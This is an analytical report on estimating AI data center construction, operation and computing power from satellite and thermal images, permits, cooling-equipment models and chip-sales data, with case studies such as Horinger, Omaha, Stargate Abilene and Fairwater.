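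Clearing land is a fairly strong sign that a developer means to build. By March 2026, SynMax had identified land clearing for 136 GW of projects, including power plants and batteries as well as data centers. Developers had canceled only one of these projects, a 150 MW solar farm, though others may still fail. SynMax also found that developers can take a very long time to put up the first structure after clearing the land, so clearing is a poor guide to when a project will open.

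The Federation of American Scientists checked a developer's announcements against dated images of a site in Ajman, in the UAE. Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project in October 2024. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in total, on 100,000 square meters.

Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground on the data center. An image from May 3 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but an analyst could not have inferred from it that a data center was planned. A free Sentinel-2 image from October 14 supports Khazna's claim, since it shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

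Khazna's next claim was much less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it announced in a press release that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground to the east. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from this image that the steel could not have been finished. But the image was taken 18 days before the press release, so later images are better evidence. On May 28 and June 10, builders were still covering the dark base layer with what look like concrete slabs. On August 22, four months after the press release, what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion, and the eastern end of the building had none. By November 13, the roof was well advanced.

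The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", which can't be determined from the images. But the images do show that a reader who took the press release at face value would have overestimated the building's progress by months.

Khazna also pushed back the opening date. In October 2024 it said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete the "initial project phase" in December 2026. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so an analyst could have doubted the first date without any images. The whole check used free images from Google and Sentinel-2, so it is easy to repeat, although many sites have poorer image coverage than Ajman.

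### Telling whether a site is running

Ordinary images contain only a few clues that a finished building is operating, and moving fans are among the best. A satellite records each color in an image at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored "ghosts" while a still one looks sharp. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites ghosts on many fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings at that Meta site are operating. Ghosts are poor evidence of how heavily the chips are being used, because engineers also run fans during testing and an image does not show how fast the fans are turning.

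Thermal cameras measure heat directly. When SynMax flew its drone over Vineland, New Jersey, in March 2026, the first building looked complete in ordinary photographs, with cooling units installed across the roof, but thermal images showed that the units were uniformly cold. Industry data listed February 2026 as the startup date of a second building, where workers were still putting up steel columns and wall panels. A single flight could catch a working site during a shutdown, but that is unlikely for a building that also looked unfinished in satellite images. SynMax sells these flights and has an interest in finding other people's dates wrong, but its photograph of the second building clearly shows the bare frame.

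Drones have to fly near the site, and a state can close its airspace to them. Thermal satellites avoid this problem but give less detail. The British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with 3.5-meter pixels, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the United States. According to the company, quoted in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active.

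SatVu described the image as showing "near-real-time activity", but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* points out that it came from HotSat-1, whose camera had already failed, and that the company had no working satellite in orbit at the time. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, with the same resolution. That should be fine enough to tell a hot building from a cold one, but too coarse to pick out individual chiller fans.

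Aerial photographs can also show whether a developer is obeying its permits. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 in the spring of 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The Federation of American Scientists takes this as proof that xAI was complying by then. The image is good evidence of the number of turbines at that site, but it doesn't show whether xAI moved any elsewhere.

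### Horinger, where permits are scarce

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes the study. The researchers had Huawei documents and some local announcements, but no equivalent of the American permit files that list every generator.

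The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but their rooftop cooling equipment differs. Rooftops in the South and West zones are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. Epoch AI inferred that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers.

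Epoch AI reports that the cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes the inference reasonable. Huawei might still not have finished installing it, as happened once before at a South zone building that was otherwise complete in February 2025 but got its last towers later. New towers on those roofs would be a reason to revisit the inference.

The four completed buildings with dense cooling have an estimated 286 MW of IT power, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's database entry, multiplies this capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use in the district, which gives 216 MW for all four buildings, of which 170 MW was operational by August 2026. An agent that found both 286 MW and 170 MW might think the sources disagreed if it missed that the lower figure is an estimate of the occupied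 capacity of only three of the buildings.

Epoch AI dated the start of each building from a short series of images:

- **Building 1** had colored ghosts on some of its cooling-tower fans on June 11, 2025. In March 2026 there was also what looked like water vapor above some of the towers.
- **Building 4** had its towers by March 5, 2026, but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 12 there were ghosts on the fans and cars parked outside.
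- **Building 5** was almost complete on May 12, 2026, and showed moving fans on August 18.
- **Building 2** looked complete from the outside but showed no sign of operation. A local government announcement said that it had passed a completion filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to install servers and estimated a start in late December.

These dates are the days on which a satellite image showed a building running, so the true start could be weeks or months earlier. Building 4 could have started at any time between March 5 and May 12. The database entry also lists no observations between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap of almost nine months. These dates are precise enough to follow a campus that takes years to build, but not to enforce a rule that a site must not open before a certain day.

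Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's operational buildings hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the interval. Despite the wide interval, the study therefore gives good reason to believe that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2. It gives much weaker support for ranking Horinger among Chinese sites. Epoch AI names two that probably match or slightly exceed it, VNET's in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu.

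### How far the doubts about satellite tracking still hold

In late 2024, Heim and Pilz expressed doubts about using images to track the spread of computing power, and the Horinger study partly supports them. No image showed which chips were in the buildings. Epoch AI inferred the chip models from estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after their sale. If Huawei had sent older chips to Horinger, or left some racks empty, the images would look the same.

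They seem to have been too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites. The Federation of American Scientists offers the Colossus site as a test. The local utility had labeled one substation there as 8 MW and another, still to be built, as 150 MW. A third looked about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. This matches the utility's public statements, but the utility had announced the additional 150 MW in May 2025, before the October image that shows the third substation, so the inference was not much of a prediction. Epoch AI's estimate from cooling equipment is a better test. It gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

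A range that wide can't distinguish 300 MW from 350 MW, but it can disprove a company's claim to have a gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists claims only broad estimates of capacity, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

### Searching without an address

In all of these cases, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images are much use for finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look too generic. Searching a whole country by eye would also take far too long, so an automatic classifier like Joshua Clymer's is attractive.

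His 2025 test, in which the classifier found every site above 10 MW, is encouraging for large data centers. The four smaller sites it missed were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were tested, so it is hard to judge the perfect score. If there were ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of all large data centers would still have had about a 6 percent chance of finding them all. The four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

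Physical reasons also support a limit near 10 MW. Large cooling towers only make economic sense above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers next to such a small building stands out. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and all the equipment for a 100 kW data center fits in a shipping container. A classifier could still miss sites of any size, such as Amazon's buildings without visible fans or sites that an operator tries to hide.

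Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report a false alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate in a wide search. If a classifier examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, so about half of the flagged buildings could be false alarms. People or agents could check 1,000 buildings against permits and sharper images, but not the 100,000 that an error rate of one in ten would produce.

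Newer automated work mostly avoids this problem by starting from sites already identified. SynMax's satellite system tracks the construction stage of known projects, and it had correctly not marked the first Vineland building as complete. Janosov's method also looks for change at known data centers. Monitoring known sites is easier than picking out data centers from millions of other buildings, and is probably where image models are most useful to a verifier today.

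### When image providers hold back pictures

All of this depends on images from a small number of companies and agencies, several of which stopped supplying them during the 2026 war with Iran.

In early July, the American company Planet Labs restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9 (Кенер, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, 2026). Some had been unavailable for nearly four months, longer than Building 4 at Horinger took to go from unfinished to running. Planet had kept taking pictures, so analysts could fill in the history afterward, but anyone who needed to check a site in the affected area in April or May had to use other sources.

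The European Union also began to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026) reports that the foreign ministers of all 27 member states agreed to this on July 13, after a diplomatic request from the United States in May. A day's delay hardly matters for tracking construction. It is more worrying for verifiers that the main free alternative to commercial images also changed its policy at the United States' request.

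The restrictions returned in the autumn. In *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, Abdel-Ghani (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. By December 2, commercial companies were limiting their imaging of the Middle East, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using the images to target US military sites.

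That is a serious reason to withhold images, and it is unrelated to data centers. But the Gulf states are building some of the largest AI sites outside the United States and China, and a restriction on the whole region covers those sites as well as the airbases. A government that can restrict images of a war could also ask suppliers to withhold images of its own data centers or an ally's. Verifiers can reduce the risk by buying from suppliers in several countries and saving copies of free images as they appear, but neither precaution helps if every supplier agrees to the same request.

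## Turning the evidence into an estimate of computing power

Permits and images show cooling units, generators and megawatts, but not chips, so a researcher has to estimate computing power in H100e through several conversions, each using a measured or assumed factor. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and default factors, so an AI agent can apply them and a reader can check the result.

### From cooling equipment to chips

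Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment is a good guide to the power of the computers. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the space the unit takes up. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The estimate of IT power is then:

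IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. It should be somewhere between 1 and the peak PUE, which gives the next step:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

By default, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. It got the 1.4 by averaging industry figures of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, for data centers above 30 MW, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis, for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers' figure is lower because they run more efficient sites. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 over 2025, though its peak should be a little higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days.

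Cooling accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't reach the computers, according to SemiAnalysis, so the ratio of facility power to IT power depends heavily on the cooling design. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, puts the ratio near 1.10 for new liquid-cooled facilities and at about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. If a site's true ratio is 1.1, a researcher who divides its facility power by 1.4 will underestimate its IT power by about a fifth.

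The next formula converts IT power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power that the manufacturer designs the chip to draw. The server overhead, 1.53, covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each server. It comes from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 B200 chips. The IT overhead, 1.14, covers equipment such as the switches that connect servers, and comes from an Nvidia reference design and advice from experts. Epoch AI also applies the combined factor of 1.74 to other companies' servers, so its estimates for Google's and Amazon's own chips depend on a ratio taken from an Nvidia rack. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the three overheads multiply to 2.44, so the AI chips get only about 41 percent of the facility's power.

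The last step converts chips into the common unit:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The number at the end is the H100's peak rate for calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format that most of the largest training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. Nvidia's data sheet lists a rate twice as high "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations with zeros, but most workloads can't use it. If an agent takes a new chip's rate with sparsity and divides it by the H100's rate without sparsity, its estimate will be twice as high as it should be. Companies often use other number formats when they run finished models, so H100e is a better measure of training capacity than of the capacity to serve users.

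If the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI looks up which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it would assume B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025. The ownership data come partly from Epoch AI's own studies of xAI's and Amazon's data centers, so the method could become circular. To prevent this, Epoch AI uses only the ownership figures it derived independently.

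Researchers can also use the chip formula in reverse. If a company discloses how many chips a site has, multiplying that number by the power per chip and the two overheads gives the IT power. Epoch AI trusts this result more than one based on cooling equipment, but companies seldom disclose enough to calculate it.

### Google Omaha and the missing seven towers

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a building at Google's Omaha site that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It reports that the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. It checks this against the site's permit, which lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry rule equates three gallons per minute with one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1 percent of the model's figure.

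But the permitted flow of 144,480 gallons per minute is for 14 towers, seven at each of two buildings, according to the *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) from NDEE, Nebraska's environmental regulator. Each tower has two fan cells, and each cell has a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. One building's seven towers therefore have a flow of 72,240 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 106 MW. Either the model overestimated the building's cooling by a factor of two, or the 210.5 MW is for both buildings and Epoch AI's description is wrong.

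The description is more likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's database gives each Omaha building 79 MW of IT power, which fits 105 MW of cooling much better than 210 MW. Cleanview's *Omaha* lists the first building at 87 MW.

The backup generators also support the lower figure. NDEE lists 81 large generators for the two buildings, with a combined maximum fuel heat input of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators turn roughly 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so they could supply about 235 MW. That is enough for two buildings with about 95 MW of facility power each, but it would fall well short if each building needed 210 MW of cooling.

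The cooling model therefore probably did well at Omaha, but an AI agent that repeated the published description would report twice the true capacity. It could make an even bigger mistake by reading the generators' fuel figures as electrical output. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions LLC, so the agent would also need a second source to connect the permit to Google, such as 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*, which identifies the company as Google's representative.

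The close match between 210.5 and 211.7 MW is also weaker evidence than it looks. A permit gives the flow of water, but the heat it carries also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The industry rule is based on a drop of about 10°F. With a drop of 15°F, the same flow would remove 50% more heat.

The 105 MW of cooling is about 1.33 times the 79 MW of IT power, a higher ratio than the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI normally assumes for Google. One spare tower in each building would explain the difference, since the other six in each would provide about 90 MW in total. Spare equipment is common in data centers, and it looks the same from above as equipment in daily use.

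### Stargate Abilene, from megawatts to H100e

For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, including direct reports, the cooling model and the chip model. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The rest of the calculation, for one building, goes as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
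|---|---|---|
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ peak PUE of 1.4 | 105 MW |
| IT power per chip | 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 | 2,093 W |
| Number of chips | 105 MW ÷ 2,093 W | About 50,200 |
| Compute | 50,200 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | About 127,000 H100e |

The 1,200 watts and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second are Nvidia's specifications for a B200 chip in a GB200 NVL72 rack. The result agrees with the site's database entry, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), which lists about 50,000 chips and 127,000 H100e for the first building. They agree partly because Epoch AI chose 147 MW for its consistency with the other evidence. The lowest of the six figures would have given about 120,000 H100e, and the highest 164,000.

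Even a disclosed number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name "GB200" for a unit that contains two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. At Abilene, the power estimate rules out the other reading, because 50,000 of the double units in each building would contain 100,000 chips and need 209 MW of IT power, about twice what the building has.

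On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. An earlier version of Epoch AI's database entry listed 421 MW for four buildings, or about 105 MW each, which is about 2 percent higher. Oracle's statement is good evidence that the figure is right, but Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the match shows little about how accurate the cooling model would have been without the companies' help.

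The database entry also gives a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Epoch AI calculates cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so an agent shouldn't treat this figure as further evidence of the site's size.

### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases and found its estimates near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model's estimates with a less direct reference, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and they fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure should be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

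These figures probably make the model look better than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, using both the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model adjusted to fit one set of sites usually does worse on new ones. Many of the reference values are also estimates, so an error in the assumed power per chip could affect both sides of the comparison. The manufacturers' specifications allow for much larger errors, since a cooling unit's capacity can range from half to double what the model predicts, depending on its operating conditions.

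An independent test would need sites whose data was not used to build or tune the model. The researchers would have to record their estimates before learning the answers, and the answers would have to come from meters or engineers' tests. The sites should also include different cooling systems, climates and manufacturers. About 20 sites would be enough for a useful first test. If the claim of 80 percent is correct, about 16 of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the chance that 12 or fewer would be is only about 3 percent. The reports that European operators file with their governments could supply some of the answers if officials released them.

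Researchers may soon be able to run a partial test at Omaha. In *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to allow 24 more cooling towers there. Researchers could estimate the towers' capacity from images before looking up the permitted flow. The test would be easy if Google installed the same towers as before, and harder if it chose a new design.

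### When the cooling model fails

Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and its tower model gave 1.5 GW. A simple calculation that treats the condensers as towers gives a similar figure. Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware. The evaporative towers at Omaha remove about 7.5 MW of heat per fan. At that rate, Fairwater's fans would remove about 1.3 GW, or nearly 1.6 GW after allowing for their larger size.

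Fairwater's cooling water stays in closed pipes while fans blow air past them. Evaporating water absorbs a lot of heat, so a fan in a cooling tower can remove several times as much heat as a similar fan blowing over dry pipes. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power and 446,000 H100e. It bases these figures on company disclosures, regulatory filings, images and chip data, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources.

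An error that large is easy to spot, but a 50 percent error would have looked plausible and might have gone unnoticed. An agent should therefore calculate a result for each type of cooling the image could show, and report all the results if it can't tell which is right.

The site's future was still uncertain after the cooling type was corrected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, when the fourth building was due to open, but described this estimate as more speculative than most. Microsoft has since redesigned part of the site, and Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings with 2.26 GW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that is 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, so the projected total has changed much less than the number of buildings or the date.

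Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so estimates for these buildings have to rely on permits, utility statements and company disclosures. If those are missing, a researcher may have little more than the size of the building to go on.

### Estimating power from floor area

An agent with no better evidence might estimate a building's power by multiplying its floor area, which is easy to measure from the roof, by an average power density. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiled data on 403 large American sites that were operating between May 2024 and April 2025. On average, the sites had 39.9 MW of facility power, or about 1,600 watts per square meter of floor. The paper uses this density only to check that its power figures are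 plausible.

The method would underestimate power at the two sites already discussed. One Abilene building has an area of 484,960 square feet, or about 45,000 square meters, according to Glenn Lockwood's online notes. At 1,600 watts per square meter, its facility power would be 72 MW, about half of Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW. The first Omaha building has 303,126 square feet, according to Cleanview. The same calculation gives 45 MW, compared with Cleanview's own figure of 87 MW and about 95 MW from Epoch AI's estimate.

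Both buildings have a power density of roughly 3,300 watts per square meter, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Two buildings are far too few to justify doubling the factor to match them, and chip makers keep fitting more power into each rack. Guidi and colleagues declined to define a hyperscale data center by its floor area partly because newer AI sites can use much more power in the same space.

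Roof area also understates floor area when a building has several stories. The buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus have three stories, so an agent that measured only their roofs would miss two-thirds of the floor area. Floor area is most useful for catching large errors, such as the 1.5 GW figure for Fairwater.

### Separating AI sites from ordinary data centers

The chip formula gives an estimate for any data center, even one with no AI chips. An agent that applied the Abilene factors to an ordinary data center with 100 MW of IT power would report about 121,000 H100e that don't exist.

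Epoch AI has made a smaller mistake of this kind. It believed that Meta had refitted five existing data centers at its Prometheus site in Ohio with 129,000 H100 chips, and that a tent-like building there was also for AI. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that an industry expert familiar with the project said otherwise. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed the six buildings from its estimate, which cut the site's projected compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. A search of public records can't be relied on to provide the kind of knowledge the expert had.

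In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) used statistics to look for AI sites in an inventory of 9,946 data centers worldwide. They found clear public evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI infrastructure at only 181. They treated the rest as unknown rather than ordinary, since an operator may not have disclosed what it installed. They therefore used positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on confirmed examples of one class and a large group of unknowns.

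Their model is a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. It finds combinations of power capacity, power per rack, cooling design, PUE and size that are more common among the confirmed AI sites. The researchers turned these combinations into simple rules and tested them on companies that were not in the training data. They measured success by "enrichment", the share of confirmed AI sites among the facilities a rule selects divided by their share in the whole test group. If 5 percent of the test group were confirmed AI sites and 20 percent of the facilities selected by a rule were, the rule's enrichment would be 4.

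Testing on unseen companies is a good safeguard against the kind of tuning problem seen in Epoch AI's cooling model, but it can't fix bias in the training examples. Xie and colleagues' model learns from AI sites that left public evidence, and a secretive operator's site may look different. They therefore present the model as a way to narrow the search and don't claim that it can classify each site definitively.

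They also give each borderline site a weight between 0 and 1, based on how often it stayed in the AI group when they varied the evidence 5,000 times. They warn that this weight is neither a fully calibrated probability nor the share of the site's electricity that AI uses. An agent would be misusing the weight if it multiplied a 100 MW site by 0.6 and reported 60 MW of AI power.

To estimate power, Xie and colleagues try nine methods in a fixed order. They start with reported IT power or validated site power, then try the number of racks, the floor space of the computer halls and other building data. They use a chip count only when all of these are missing, whereas Epoch AI prefers chip counts to estimates based on cooling equipment. The difference may come from the scale of the two projects. Epoch AI can study a site closely enough to work out whether "100,000 chips" describes what is installed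 or what the owner hopes to buy, which is much harder for thousands of sites.

### Power, chip type or use

Once a researcher knows that a site is for AI, the type of chip is usually the largest remaining source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's figures for Omaha show this clearly because every building there has the same estimated IT power, so the differences in compute come from the chips that Epoch AI assumes:

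| Omaha building | Opening date | IT power | Compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

At another site, Epoch AI counts a 79 MW building that opened in January 2023 as only 21,000 H100e. Among operating buildings, the same power therefore corresponds to anywhere from 21,000 to 111,000 H100e, a more than fivefold range.

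Knowing the owner and the opening date narrows this range considerably, because companies mostly install the chips they are buying at the time. The estimate can still easily be off by a factor of two if a building opens as a new generation of chips arrives, or if the owner later replaces the old ones. Suppose the chips contribute a factor of 2 uncertainty and the power a factor of 1.4, with each range covering 80 percent of cases. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.2. Measuring the power perfectly would only reduce that to 2, while identifying the chips would reduce it to 1.4. After a certain point, an agent should look for supplier announcements and server photographs instead of sharper pictures of the roof.

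The chips at Abilene are fairly well known, and the main question has been how many buildings are running. Epoch AI had assumed four were operational from April 1, 2026. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was in operation, which implied that only two buildings were running. Epoch AI corrected the entry the same day, but its figure had been double the correct number for three weeks.

It then estimated that the third and fourth buildings had started by May 23. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were still not online in June.

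The site's current total of 1,019,000 H100e includes about 255,000 for two buildings that Oracle had not yet delivered in September. Epoch AI expected them to open by early November because the eighth building looked about as finished in March as the third had in September 2025, and it assumed the third had opened seven months later, in April. But the same entry now gives May 23 as the third building's opening date, which would move the eighth's to late November. Oracle has given no date for either building, so a cautious verifier would report 618 MW and 764,000 H100e as delivered and list the rest separately.

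Xie and colleagues handle new sites differently, assuming that the load builds up in equal yearly steps. A site with a three-year ramp therefore gets a third of its full load in its first year. This makes sense for a large inventory, but it could seriously underestimate the load of a fast project. For example, Epoch AI believes that Abilene's first building went from its first racks to full operation in about three months.

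An estimate in H100e measures what the installed chips could do at their peak, so it doesn't depend on the share of capacity in use. That share matters a great deal for claims about electricity or about how much computing a company has actually done. Guidi and colleagues calculated electricity use for the same sites at average loads from 48 to 70 percent of capacity, and the total rose from 68 to 99 terawatt-hours a year.

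The comparison between Fairwater and Los Angeles depends on the same assumption. Epoch AI compared the site's projected 3.3 GW with the city's average use of 2.4 GW in 2023. If the 3.3 GW is a capacity, as Epoch AI's site estimates normally are, the site would use 2.0 to 2.6 GW on average, at the typical 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Fairwater might therefore use more power than Los Angeles, or somewhat less.

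## Estimating total growth when some sites are missing

The recorded total is the sum of the estimates for every known site, so it rises when a database's coverage improves as well as when companies install more chips. Epoch AI's coverage rose from 15 percent in November 2025 to 44 percent in September 2026 and 46 percent on December 3. That increase alone would have roughly tripled the recorded total.

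Suppose the world's compute also doubled every seven months, a widely reported rate. Over those 13 months it would have grown by a factor of 2^(13/7), or about 3.6, and the recorded total would have risen elevenfold:

Growth in recorded total = growth in coverage × growth in real compute ≈ 3.1 × 3.6 ≈ 11

A list of sites can also grow without covering a much larger share of the world's computing power, because the world total is growing too. Epoch AI's list grew from 86 sites in mid-September 2026 to 99 by the end of November, but its coverage rose by only two percentage points. If the world's computing power grows 2.6 times a year, it increases by about 23 percent in eleven weeks. At that rate, the list's coverage would have fallen from 44 percent to 36 percent if the computing power it counted had stayed the same.

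### What coverage is a share of

The coverage figures use slightly different definitions. In November 2025, Epoch AI compared about 2.5 million H100e at 13 American sites with roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered to customers. That is nearly 17 percent, though Epoch AI reported it as about 15 percent. The December 2026 figure is a share of "deployed" compute, which suggests chips in use, and delivered chips can wait weeks or months before they are turned on.

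The difference between compute sold and compute operating matters when sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were operating if installation takes three months. If the same ratio of operating to sold compute held in November 2025, the 13 sites had about 21 percent of the compute in use. In that case, coverage has roughly doubled since then, rather than tripled.

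The definitions are easy to mix up. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15 percent to a later world total of 20.2 million H100e, which would mean the list had 3 million when it actually had 2.5 million.

An agent gains no information by dividing the recorded total by the coverage to correct for missing sites. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing its list with its own estimate of chip sales, so the division just returns that estimate. The result is also very uncertain. With coverage anywhere from 30 to 79 percent, the world's compute could be 1.3 to 3.3 times the recorded total.

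### Separating new chips from new information

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic changelog, sorts changes into newly added sites, revisions and build-out at known sites. These labels aren't reliable enough for an agent to measure growth by counting only the build-out. On October 28, 2026, the changelog listed an increase at the Stargate site in Abilene, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, as a revision. Most of the increase was real growth recorded late, since Oracle had reported delivering the buildings by September 10.

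Four days later, the changelog added the last two buildings at Abilene as build-out, on the date Epoch AI had projected in a table made around June. A fivefold jump at another site, Lake Mariner, also fell on its projected date. Some build-out entries therefore seem to be forecasts whose dates have passed rather than observations of chips.

Revisions can also erase recorded growth. According to its changelog, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e on November 1 and cut it to 53,000 five days later, mostly because it had changed its view of which chips were there.

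Researchers can measure growth from a list more accurately by recalculating the earlier totals using everything known today. If they find a site in 2026 that opened in 2024, they add its compute to the 2024 total. This removes most of the false growth that comes from discovering existing sites. Some bias remains because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, which makes the older totals too low and growth look too fast.

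The agent should also check for duplicates. The table behind Epoch AI's chart of the largest sites contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site. The duplicate doesn't affect the chart, because Omaha has never been the largest site, but an agent that added up the table would count Omaha twice.

### Counting from chip sales

Researchers can estimate the world's compute without finding any buildings, by working out how many chips the manufacturers have sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the main designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia is the largest and discloses the most. For each of its chip models, the calculation is roughly:

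Number of chips = revenue from AI computing × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia had $102.3 billion of such revenue. About 80 percent came from its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, which sold for an average of about $28,000 each. That gives about 2.9 million Hopper chips.

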